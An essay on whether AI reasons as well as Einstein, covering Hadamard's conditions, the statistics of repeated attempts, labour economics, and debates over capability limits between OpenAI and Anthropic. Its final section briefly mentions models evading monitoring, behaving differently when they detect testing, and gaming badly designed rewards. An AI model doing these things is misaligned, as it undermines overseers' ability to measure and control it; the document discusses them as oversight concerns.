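When γ is one half, the model makes one discovery for every false suggestion, and when γ is one tenth, it makes one for every nine. Under the protocol of Benrimoh and colleagues, a test ends when the system insists on a wrong answer, so a machine with one good theory among ten ideas has to pick out the good one to submit. Huang and colleagues found that some weaker models came up with laws that fitted the data about as well as the leading models' laws, but then submitted worse ones.

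### Choosing the right principle

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, think this kind of choice is the main thing AI lacks in physics. They sort discoveries into three rough categories: new solutions and predictions, such as predicting how a protein folds; new equations and laws, such as Kepler's; and new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus or general relativity. In July 2026 they could list AI discoveries in the first two categories but none in the third.

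They argue that the hard part is estimating which idea will be worth years of work, rather than being creative. They point to AI's surprising solution of the unit distance problem to argue that a machine can easily produce new ideas when it can search through enough of them. Top physicists have a feeling for which ideas are worth pursuing, but they rarely write it down, so models have little text to learn it from. Models also learn to favour answers that sound right to most experts, which is a disadvantage in finding a revolutionary theory because most experts think it sounds wrong at first.

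Their remedies include training AI to propose questions and to pursue an unpopular idea long enough to test it. They also want software in which a machine can adopt temporary axioms, work out the consequences and revise the axioms when it reaches a contradiction. Lean can't do this by itself, because its checks don't show when physicists should replace the axioms.

Shalyt and colleagues support both the 1911 test and tests in invented universes, partly because either could help explain a lack of AI discoveries in real physics. If AI found simple theories in these tests but no new ones in nature, the remaining laws might be too complicated, or too hard to test, for anyone to find.

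Their account slightly oversimplifies how Einstein worked when they say that he started from abstract principles, not from data about Mercury's orbit, and looked for evidence only after he had a theory. He was already hoping to explain Mercury's orbit in 1907. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that an early version of the theory accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds per century that Newton's theory left unexplained. The final version accounted for all 43, which helped convince him that it was right. A machine in the Einstein test could also use Mercury's orbit to reject its own wrong theories, since astronomers had published the necessary figures long before 1911.

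## Why comparison with the rarest reasoners is ill-posed

Whether a machine passes or fails the Einstein test doesn't show whether it reasons as well as Einstein did, because the question "Does AI reason as well as Einstein?" leaves out most of the information needed to answer it.

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced three conditions that are useful for checking a question like this. A mathematical problem is well-posed if it has a solution, if it has only one, and if a small change in the data changes the solution only slightly. Predicting how heat will spread along a metal bar meets all three conditions. Working out how the heat was distributed an hour ago fails the third, because very different starting patterns fade into nearly the same one, so a tiny measurement error can greatly change the answer.

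Hadamard was writing about equations, so applying his conditions to a question about reasoning is only an analogy. But the analogy helps separate three faults in the comparison with Einstein: nobody knows his level of ability, there are many fair ways to match his circumstances, and the verdict can depend on how many attempts the AI gets.

### Is there an Einstein level to match?

Researchers who doubt a human baseline can usually retest the people in it, but they can't test Einstein, who died in 1955 and, as far as anyone knows, never took an intelligence test. Leslie (2026) argues in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI* that Einstein wasn't obviously more intelligent than physicists such as Max Planck and Niels Bohr, and that insight set him apart. This is plausible, but nobody measured intelligence or insight in any of the three. We infer Einstein's insight from his discoveries, so we have no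 separate measure of it to compare with a machine's.

The rarest reasoners' discoveries are few and unrepeatable, and we picked them out because they succeeded. Selecting people this way can make luck look like skill. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right.

Einstein's record can't be mere luck of this kind, since he made several major discoveries in different parts of physics, including three in 1905. But selection still exaggerates his ability, because we remember his work of 1905 and 1915 and tend to overlook the three decades he spent searching unsuccessfully for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism. The standard for a machine would be very different if we compared it with Einstein in 1945 instead of in 1905 or 1915.

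We also rarely count the people who tried and failed. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) examines "multiples", discoveries that several scientists make independently. Merton pointed out that even in these cases, we usually know who made the discovery but not how many others worked on the same problem without solving it. Without that number, we can't calculate how likely a scientist was to succeed.

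Merton used multiples to explain what a genius is. In his view, other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken many of them. If Einstein had never lived, one physicist might have found special relativity, another might have explained the behaviour of light, and several more might have worked out general relativity. Being as good as Einstein would then mean something like being as good as a sizeable group of other physicists.

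*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a 1961 passage in which Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that more than one person makes independently, including those that only one person made. This is hard to test because once someone publishes a discovery, other people stop looking for it, so we can't find out who else would have made it later.

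### Einstein's helpers and his rival

*Einstein was no lone genius* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) argues that even general relativity was not the work of one mind. When Einstein needed the mathematics of curved space in 1912, he told his friend Marcel Grossmann, an expert in non-Euclidean geometry, that he would go crazy without his help. According to *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (Sauer, 2013), the theory they published in 1913 had all the ingredients of the final one except the correct field equations, which describe how matter curves space and time.

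Einstein and Grossmann had been in the same small class at university. Sauer gives the results of their final examinations in 1900, in which the highest possible mark was 6:

| Student | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Louis Kollros | 5.45 |
| Marcel Grossmann | 5.23 |
| Jakob Ehrat | 5.14 |
| Albert Einstein | 4.91 |
| Mileva Marić | 4.0 (failed) |

Einstein and Marić specialised in physics and the others in mathematics, so their marks aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone picking out the rare reasoner in that class at the time would have had little reason to choose Einstein, whom we choose now because of what he did later.

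Michele Besso, an engineer, warned Einstein in August 1913 that their new theory failed for rotating systems. Einstein ignored him and discovered two years later that Besso was right. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the shift in Mercury's orbit so quickly that the mathematician David Hilbert marvelled at it. Einstein was quick because he was adapting calculations that he and Besso had made in 1913. His Mercury paper doesn't mention Besso. Janssen, in *Einstein and Besso*, thinks Besso's work would have justified making him a co-author, but doesn't regard the two men as equal partners.

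Few people outside physics have heard of Grossmann or Besso. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, Merton describes how famous scientists tend to get too much credit for joint work and for discoveries that lesser-known scientists also made. His evidence includes interviews with Nobel laureates who said they had benefited from this. Their testimony is fairly persuasive because they had no obvious reason to play down their own achievements. It implies that a scientist's reputation is a poor measure of what they could have done alone.

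Hilbert was more a rival than a helper. He became interested in the problem after Einstein lectured at Göttingen in the summer of 1915, and he presented his own paper on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final field equations. The earlier date doesn't show that Hilbert found the equations first, because *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II* (2012) reports that the printer's proofs of his paper, stamped 6 December, don't state them explicitly. Hilbert rewrote the paper before it appeared in March 1916.

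*The Relativity of Discovery* concludes that Einstein can't have taken his final step from Hilbert's paper. Hilbert didn't claim the theory as his own. In the printed version of his paper, quoted in *Did Einstein "Nostrify" Hilbert's Final Form of the Field Equations* (2014), he credits Einstein with the "magnificent theory of general relativity".

The episode suggests that somebody else might soon have found the last step. But Hilbert started from Einstein's idea that gravity is part of the geometry of space and time, and nobody else has a comparable claim to that idea. So the largest share of the theory belongs to Einstein. Still, a machine that worked alone would be compared with a man who had help from at least half a dozen colleagues.

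Einstein presumably had some real level of ability, even if nobody can measure it. But to say how likely he was to find general relativity, we would have to imagine his life starting again from 1907 and decide what could turn out differently. He succeeds if everything stays the same, but he may not if Grossmann takes a job in another city. When we ask whether AI can match him, we don't specify which of these lives we mean.

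### Many fair ways to match the conditions

Suppose everyone agreed on Einstein's level. Examiners would still have to give the machine conditions comparable to his, and they could reasonably do so in many ways:

| What to match | One reasonable choice | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Everything in print by 1911 | Only what Einstein probably read |
| Effort | Eight years of work | The energy his brain used in eight years |
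| Help | None | A geometer, an engineer and an astronomer |
| Tools | The equivalent of pen and paper | Any software |
| Result | A theory that people can understand | Predictions that are at least as accurate |

Five choices with two options each give 32 versions of the test, and a machine could pass some and fail others. The choice between matching energy and matching time alone makes a large difference. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so Einstein's used about 1,400 kilowatt-hours in eight years. A server with eight powerful AI chips can draw 10 kilowatts, and would use that much energy in six days. If the examiners matched time instead, the server would run for all eight years and do about 500 times as much computing.

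The last row of the table matters because many recent AI successes in science are accurate predictions without a theory. Shalyt and colleagues give the example of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model that learned from data and has no explicit laws of fluid motion. If a similar model predicted orbits and the bending of starlight better than general relativity does, but nobody could extract any principle from it, it would be better than Einstein at predicting without having produced anything like his theory.

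Shalyt and colleagues judge a discovery by whether it brings more phenomena under a simpler and more powerful mathematical structure. This seems a good standard for theories, but it measures the result, not the reasoning behind it. They note that James Clerk Maxwell reached his theory of electromagnetism using an imaginary mechanism of tiny vortices. Physicists later dropped the vortices and kept the equations. An examiner grading Maxwell's reasoning might have given him a lower score than one grading only his equations.

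People who compare AI with Einstein also disagree about which of his abilities matter. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues in *The Einstein AI model* that geniuses are not just extremely good students, and that the skill that matters is asking questions nobody else has dared to ask and doubting what the textbooks say. Most benchmarks test answering questions with known answers. A machine could therefore do far better than Einstein on exams and still be far worse at the kind of questioning that made him famous.

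Wolf writes that he was always a top student but found during his doctorate that he was a mediocre researcher. He also lists famous scientists and inventors who struggled at school. The list is weak evidence because it leaves out great scientists who did well at school and people who struggled there and never achieved much. The distinction between answering questions and asking them doesn't depend on the list, though, and Einstein's fourth place in a class of five is consistent with it.

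In 2025, Wolf wrote that he expected AI to produce a mathematical proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but that he wouldn't count it as an Einstein-level breakthrough. So no one can fairly accuse him of changing his standard after the proofs of 2026. Someone who thinks of Einstein mainly as a brilliant solver of hard problems could conclude from the same proofs that AI has caught up with him.

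### How the number of attempts decides the verdict

The question also doesn't specify how many attempts the machine gets. To see how much this matters, suppose one trained physicist in 1,000 would have found general relativity if given the chance.

This rate is roughly consistent with the number of physicists at the time. *Physics in 1900* (Wróblewski, 2000) estimates that about 1,100 were active worldwide in 1900. *Physics 1909* (Wróblewski, 2010) counts 1,595 authors in the papers that *Science Abstracts* listed for 1909. A rate of one in 1,000 would predict one or two discoverers in a group of either size.

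But a single success is consistent with a wide range of success rates. If 1,595 people try independently and one succeeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 63,000 to one in 286. Even this range is too precise, because most of the 1,595 weren't trying. Only 17 per cent of the papers were theoretical. In 1909, the physicist J. J. Thomson devoted most of an important address to the ether, which Einstein had abandoned four years earlier.

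Einstein's rarity also depends on whom we count. If 17 per cent of the authors were theorists, he was one of about 270 theorists. He was also one of the 1.6 billion people then alive, and counting all of them makes him about six million times rarer for the same achievement.

Now take a machine that finds the theory in one run out of 1,000, the same rate as the supposed physicists. If the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k runs is

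1 − 0.999ᵏ

| Number of runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

This machine will almost certainly fail if the examiner allows one run and probably pass if the examiner allows 1,000, even though its reasoning is the same in both cases. Going from one run to 1,000 isn't a small change in Hadamard's sense, but it may require only more money, and nothing in the original question favors either number. Whatever number the examiner picks, a single lucky run can turn a fail into a pass.

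Failures have the opposite problem, because it takes a great many of them to show anything. A machine exactly as good as the supposed physicists would fail 100 times in a row about 90 per cent of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a machine does worse than one in 1,000, we need enough failures that a machine at that rate would have had no more than a 5 per cent chance of producing them:

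0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the examiners need about 3,000 independent failures with no successes. If the human rate is one in 286, about 860 failures are enough, but if it is one in 63,000, they need about 190,000.

Cost may not prevent this. Each of OpenAI's October results probably cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, and at that price 3,000 runs would cost $300,000 to $3 million. However, a problem that took Einstein eight years might need much longer runs.

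Independence is harder to achieve. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same AI system can give wildly different results when it repeats a complex task, which is a good reason to run it many times. But all runs of one model share the same training and blind spots. Suppose half of all models of a certain kind would find the theory once in 500 runs, and the other half never would because their training left something out. The average rate is still one in 1,000. If we choose one of these models at random and run it 1,000 times, it has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 63 per cent if the runs were independent. More runs can't raise the chance above 50 per cent, because half the models would never find the theory.

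3,000 failures by one model are strong evidence about that model with those instructions, but weaker evidence about other models. Physicists in 1909 weren't independent of one another either, since most had learned the same physics from similar books.

Einstein needed more than one attempt to find his field equations. He and Grossmann published the wrong ones in June 1913, and by the end of 1914 he was confident enough to write a long account of that theory. Janssen and Renn describe how he published new equations in early November 1915, then changed them a week later and again two weeks after that. Einstein would have failed in 1913 under the protocol that Benrimoh and colleagues proposed, which ends the test when the system insists on an answer.

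The human side of the comparison also includes hidden attempts. Einstein was the most successful of more than 1,000 physicists. The best result in a group depends on the group's size as well as its members' ability. If test scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 people will score about 138 on average, the best of 1,000 about 149 and the best of 10,000 about 158. A machine that scored 145 would usually beat the best person in the smallest group and lose to the best in the other two.

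Because a maximum is so uncertain, Burnell and colleagues don't use the top human score as a threshold. Statisticians often estimate uncertainty by redrawing a sample from itself many times, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the result varies. This works well for an average but badly for a maximum, because about 63 per cent of the redrawn samples include the same top scorer and so give the same answer. The method also can't show how well the best person outside the sample would have done.

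### What one success would prove

Supporters of the comparison can reply that they don't need a success rate, because a single success proves that something is possible. Einstein had an ordinary human brain, as far as anyone can tell, so his theory shows what such a brain can achieve, even though almost nobody achieves it. Demis Hassabis wants to know whether an artificial system can achieve as much, and a machine that found general relativity after 999 failures would show that it can.

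This defence preserves an important part of the comparison. Tom Zahavy claims that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to new axioms. A language model that made the jump once would refute that claim, provided that nobody had leaked the theory to it, regardless of how much Grossmann had helped Einstein or how many physicists had tried.

However, blind search could also find the theory eventually, so "possible" has to mean possible within a stated budget that is far too small for blind search.

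Someone also has to recognise the right theory. Examiners who already know general relativity can pick it out from 999 wrong theories, but in new physics nobody knows the answer yet. Einstein rejected his own wrong equations, so a machine should also choose for itself which one answer to submit from each set of runs.

Even with these limits, the defence supports the Einstein test only as a way to show that a kind of system can make such a discovery. Failures can't prove that it can't. There were 1.6 billion people in the world in 1909, and we credit one of them with the theory. Someone who had tested a few thousand at random would almost certainly have concluded that the human brain couldn't produce it.

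One success also would not show that a machine reasons as well as Einstein. He found general relativity and made several other major discoveries in a single lifetime. A machine that found general relativity once in 1,000 runs and discovered nothing else would have shown only that it could reach one of his results.

The original question has a clear answer in extreme cases. A pocket calculator doesn't reason as well as Einstein on any sensible reading, and a machine that produced a successful new theory of physics every week would surpass him on nearly all of them. For machines in between, the answer depends on the reading. AI is in this middle range as of December 2026. It has proved the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance, but it has not produced a new physical principle that physicists have accepted.

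### Questions that can be answered

Mathematicians often rescue an ill-posed problem by adding the information it lacks. The same approach works here, though it replaces one question with several:

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Can this kind of system find a theory like general relativity within a stated budget? | One success, with no leaked knowledge |
| How often does it solve hard problems that someone chose in advance, and at what cost? | Its success rate over many problems |
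| Does it do better than specialists? | The same problems, with equal numbers of people and runs |
| Which part of making a discovery does it find hardest? | A separate test of each part, and one of the whole |

The question about success rates is probably the most useful. To answer it, the examiners publish the problems, or a sealed record of them, before the test begins, and also fix in advance the number of attempts, the budget, the tools and the marking rules. Afterwards they report every attempt, including the failures.

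For example, suppose a system attempts each of 200 problems once, at $500 an attempt, and solves 12. Its success rate is 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 10 per cent, and each solution costs about $8,300. One more success would raise the rate by only half a percentage point. Using 200 different problems is also better than making 200 attempts at relativity, because a single gap in the system's training is less likely to affect every result.

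OpenAI's October results, which included full solutions to about 6 per cent of the open problems the company tried, show that a measurement like this is practical even for very hard problems. The comparison still lacks a human group that spent comparable effort on the same list.

The comparison group needn't include anyone like Einstein. Researchers could give 50 theoretical physicists a month each on a problem and run the machine 50 times, then compare the typical physicist with the typical run and the best physicist with the best run. The best of 50 theoretical physicists is still a demanding standard, and another team could repeat the comparison with 50 different physicists.

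Testing the parts of a discovery separately makes rare successes easier to study. Zhang divides the path from observations to a reviewed theory into four steps and tests each one. If a machine succeeds at each step 18 per cent of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes all four about once in 1,000 attempts. Examiners would need thousands of complete attempts to measure that final rate, but about 100 trials of each step would give a useful estimate of the step's success rate. They would still have to test some complete attempts, because a machine may do a step well in isolation but badly when it must build on its own earlier work.

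Wolf's concern about asking questions is harder to turn into a test. He suggests choosing a recent discovery that a model can't know about and seeing whether the model starts to ask the right questions. But examiners who know the discovery may read it into a vague question. They could reduce this risk by mixing the model's questions with ones that physicists wrote before the discovery, and asking judges to rate them all without knowing where each came from.

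## Whether matching human reasoning would end human advantage

Premise 4 is that the advantage people now hold rests on their reasoning, and step 5 is that a machine with the same abilities would threaten it. "Advantage" can mean at least three things here:

- **Absolute advantage** at a task means doing it better or faster than a rival.
- **Comparative advantage** at a task means giving up less other work than the rival would in order to do it. It can make someone worth employing even if the rival is better at everything.
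- **Control over the future** means having the power to decide what happens, including what happens to the machines.

People can lose one of these without losing the others. The best chess players lost their absolute advantage to computers in the 1990s, but this did not affect who controls the future.

### Worse at everything and still worth hiring

Suppose a law firm has one AI server and one lawyer. In an hour, each can do one of the following:

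| | Draft contracts | Check contracts |
|---|---|---|
| AI server | 100 | 10 |
| Lawyer | 1 | 2 |

The server is better at both tasks. But in the time each takes to check one contract, the server could draft ten and the lawyer only half of one. The lawyer therefore has a comparative advantage in checking.

If the firm needs five contracts checked and has only the server, the server spends half the hour checking and drafts 50 new contracts in the other half. If the lawyer checks two of the five, the server checks the other three in 18 minutes and drafts 70 contracts in the remaining 42. Her help adds 20 drafts to the hour's output, although she could have written only one herself.

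Her pay may still be low. She saves the firm 12 minutes of server time, so the firm won't pay her more than those 12 minutes cost:

highest hourly wage = (person's output per hour / AI's output per hour) × price of an hour of AI

If the server costs $100 an hour, the most she can earn is 2/10 × $100 = $20. If the price falls to $10, her maximum falls to $2, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed. Cheaper AI would make many goods cheaper too, but probably not land, so she might be unable to live on her wage.

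The example also assumes that server time is scarce. If the firm could run as many servers as it liked for nothing, the lawyer would have no valuable time to save. The economist Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, builds on this point to ask when people would become like horses, which lost most of their work to engines. He describes three cases:

| Computing power | Does every task need a person? | What happens to people |
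|---|---|---|
| Scarce compared with useful tasks | No | They earn the value of the computing time they save |
| Plentiful | No | Those who know less than the AI lose their jobs |
| Plentiful | Yes | Everyone has work, and wages move closer together |

Garicano uses radiology as an example of work that still needs a person. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year a model had beaten them on some benchmarks. Yet in September 2025 radiologists' pay and the demand for them were at record levels. Garicano thinks this is because real cases vary and someone has to be legally responsible. If he is right, radiologists' jobs depend partly on how well they reason and partly on the law, which legislators could change.

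Garicano thinks that even when AI can work alone, firms may prevent mass unemployment by creating new tasks. Suppose an AI solves 60 per cent of the tasks it attempts and each solution is worth $100, so an attempt is worth $60 on average. Someone first has to turn a messy need into a clear task, which includes supplying the data and arranging to check the result. If this preparation costs $20 per task, firms profit from creating tasks until they run out of spare computing power. They will then pay for computing time again, and for human work that saves it. If the preparation costs $70, firms stop creating tasks and some computers sit idle.

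This shows that very capable AI needn't make people's work worthless. But Garicano's result guarantees only that wages stay above zero, so it would still hold if they fell to $2 an hour.

### The country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected that a company could run millions of copies of one model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he asked readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist. Fortune (2026) reports that he thinks such a country might be the most serious threat to national security in a century.

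His image combines exceptional ability with speed and numbers, but speed and numbers alone could be a threat. A million copies working ten times as fast as people, day and night, would match the output of 42 million people working 40 hours a week. Even if each copy were only as good as a competent office worker or programmer, and none could have discovered relativity, together they could push down wages, flood the courts with claims or search widely used software for security flaws.

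For this reason, some researchers define important AI by its effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes how the term "transformative AI" came into use for systems that could transform society without having human-level abilities. A more recent definition by the economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (described in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) requires productivity to grow at least three to five times as fast as it has in the past, but sets no standard for how well the system reasons.

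However, copying a model can't add an ability it lacks. If a model never detects badly framed questions, a million copies of it will all answer such a question, while fifty million people would be more likely to include someone who objected.

### Where "Genius on Demand" sends human experts

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use a mathematical model to work out what people would do if companies could hire as many of Amodei's geniuses as they liked. The model places all questions on a line from 0 to 1. Only the answer to the middle question is known, and a manager decides who answers each of the others.

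Routine workers estimate an answer from what is already known. Geniuses, whether human or AI, work out the exact answer, but this takes more effort the further the question is from existing knowledge. At a distance d from the known answer, the value of each one's work is

routine worker: 1 − d/q, or 0 if d is greater than q

human genius: 1 − ηd²

AI genius: 1 − η_AI d²

Here q is the distance at which estimates become useless, while η and η_AI measure how costly it is for each kind of genius to create new knowledge. For example, if q is 0.25, η is 1 and η_AI is 3, the values are:

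| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Before AI, geniuses are scarce, so the manager assigns them to the questions where they add most to what routine workers can do. In this example, those questions start at a distance of 0.25 from existing knowledge, where routine workers' estimates become useless but new knowledge is still fairly easy to create. Once AI geniuses are plentiful, the manager assigns human geniuses to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, because their advantage over AI, (η_AI − η)d², grows with the distance d.

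Routine workers keep their old questions for a while because organisations are slow to change. In the long run, AI replaces all routine workers if η_AI is no more than 1/q². In the example, 1/q² is 16, so AI would replace them even if creating new knowledge cost it 16 times as much as it costs a human genius. The model also assumes that q is less than one half, so 1/q² is always greater than 4. Any AI that can usefully answer every question on the line has an η_AI of 4 or less, so it would eventually replace all the routine workers, even if it were much less efficient than the best human reasoners.

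The better prospects for human geniuses depend on assuming that AI is never more efficient than they are. If η_AI were smaller than η, AI would do better at every distance above zero, and its lead would be largest on the most distant questions. Since the model has an unlimited supply of AI, the manager would then have no reason to give people any work. Agrawal and colleagues note that AI may need more resources than top human experts, but they offer no evidence that this will last. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a reason to doubt that it will last in mathematics, although models still agree with experts less often than people do when judging research proposals.

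The manager also has to know how far each question is from existing knowledge, which is hard to tell in advance. A model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by combining familiar concepts, although mathematicians had expected it to need new ones. A manager who had saved that question for the most original human experts would have assigned it badly.

*Digital Abundance and Scarce Genius*, an earlier economic model, assumes that technology can copy ordinary labour and capital but not genius. Growth then depends on the supply of genius, and better technology can even lower wages. The same reasoning suggests that ordinary wages could rise if AI supplied genius, because carrying out more good ideas would take more workers. But this would help ordinary workers only if AI couldn't do that work too.

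### The parts of a job that reasoning can't speed up

Even a perfect reasoner may have to wait for experiments, equipment or other people. If reasoning takes up a share f of a project and AI makes it s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a drug study takes four months of thinking and six months of laboratory work. Thinking ten times as fast would shorten the study from ten months to 6.4, and thinking infinitely fast would shorten it to six.

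The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) uses the Manhattan Project to make a similar argument. The Los Alamos laboratory brought together some of the world's best physicists but accounted for only 4 per cent of the cost of building the atomic bomb. About 80 per cent went on plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Even these physicists needed a great deal of industry to build the bomb. But better reasoning could have saved more than 4 per cent of the cost if it had led to a much cheaper way to produce the uranium.

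Testing can hold back research in the same way. If a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month and AI raises the number its scientists think of from 12 to 20, the laboratory still tests only 10. But it may make more discoveries if the scientists can choose better hypotheses to test.

People still have an advantage over robots in physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2026 report in which robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. This advantage has little to do with higher-order reasoning. A plumber's job may be safer than a mathematician's mainly because robots are still clumsy. This counts against premise 4, at least for jobs, because employers need people for more than their reasoning.

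Checking AI's work may be a less secure role for humans. The same paper describes a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After the doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of patients when working without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. Relying on AI may have weakened the skill they would need to check it. But the evidence is weak, because the study included only 19 doctors and the patients examined before and after the change differed.

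### How much freelance work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI could complete paid projects from start to finish. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

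The AI receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass:

| When published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
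| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
The mid-2026 figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. They leave out Claude Fable 5.2, a November model that is better at coding, reasoning and vision according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best rate is probably higher now.

Some of the rise by mid-2026 came from better software around the models, which checked their work. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the mid-2026 results, explains that a second AI agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending the work back for corrections.

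AI was much worse at deciding whether the finished work was acceptable. Automated judges overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model. For now, a client may need a person to check whether the work is good.

Even a system that usually fails can be worth trying first. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. Suppose a client always pays that much for an attempt and hires a freelancer for $633 if it fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the average cost is

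150 + (1 − p) × 633

At Fable 5's success rate this is $683, which is more than it would cost to hire the freelancer from the start. With the same budget and a 40 per cent success rate, it would be about $530. An AI that fails at most projects could therefore still take work from people, although the calculation leaves out the cost of checking and assumes that the AI succeeds equally often at cheap and expensive projects.

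The automation rate covers only some kinds of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve physical labour, dealing with people or waiting a long time for results, and their final set covers only 23 of one freelance website's 64 categories. The rate also depends on more than reasoning, since an AI may understand a brief but fail because it can't use the animation software. The index always compares the AI with the professional who did the original project, so it doesn't show how often a second professional would have matched the first.

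### Keeping control over the future

People sometimes control others who reason better than they do. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but the American government decided how to use it. If AI were in the physicists' position, people could remain in charge even if it reasoned better than they did at everything. But the physicists needed food and salaries, and the government could have arrested them, whereas AI may not be constrained in these ways. The comparison with other animals is less reassuring, because people control them largely through intelligence and cooperation. Which comparison fits AI better depends on whether people can see what it is doing and stop it.

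People might also hand over control voluntarily. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that they would face strong pressure to do so even if AI shared their aims. If one company's AI can agree a deal in minutes while a rival waits a week for its directors, the rival has a reason to stop asking them, even if AI negotiates no better than they do.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that reliably has the aims people intend) could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

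They suggest measuring AI mainly by perplexity, which they call their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers usually report its logarithm,

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69, and a lower score is better.

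In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model scoring about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He defends the measure by arguing that it stays informative after models master a benchmark.

But perplexity doesn't show how a model compares with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people are worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure AI passed human level years ago, when it was plainly worse than people at most reasoning. A limit at 0.70 might be sensible, but it would limit how well AI predicts text (here, OpenAI's own code), and someone would still have to work out what that means for human control.

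On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in response. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers the measure an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, so it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with an index that combines many benchmarks:

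| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Pachocki had already acknowledged that reasoning in steps makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's graph that almost all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

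Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. For example, a company might choose training data that made its model worse at predicting the test text but no worse at anything else. A limit on pretraining could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to optimize for high scores.

He would combine measures including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside companies, and companies to wait before using a new model to build the next one. Tests of evasion are a better guide to control than perplexity is, and they don't require anyone to define human-level reasoning. But a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

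PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Altman and Brockman also haven't specified which people AI should be compared with, or whether those people may use AI. If they may use it, each better model also makes them more capable, so the limit could keep rising with the technology it is meant to restrain. In parts of mathematics, AI has already surpassed the best people working without it.
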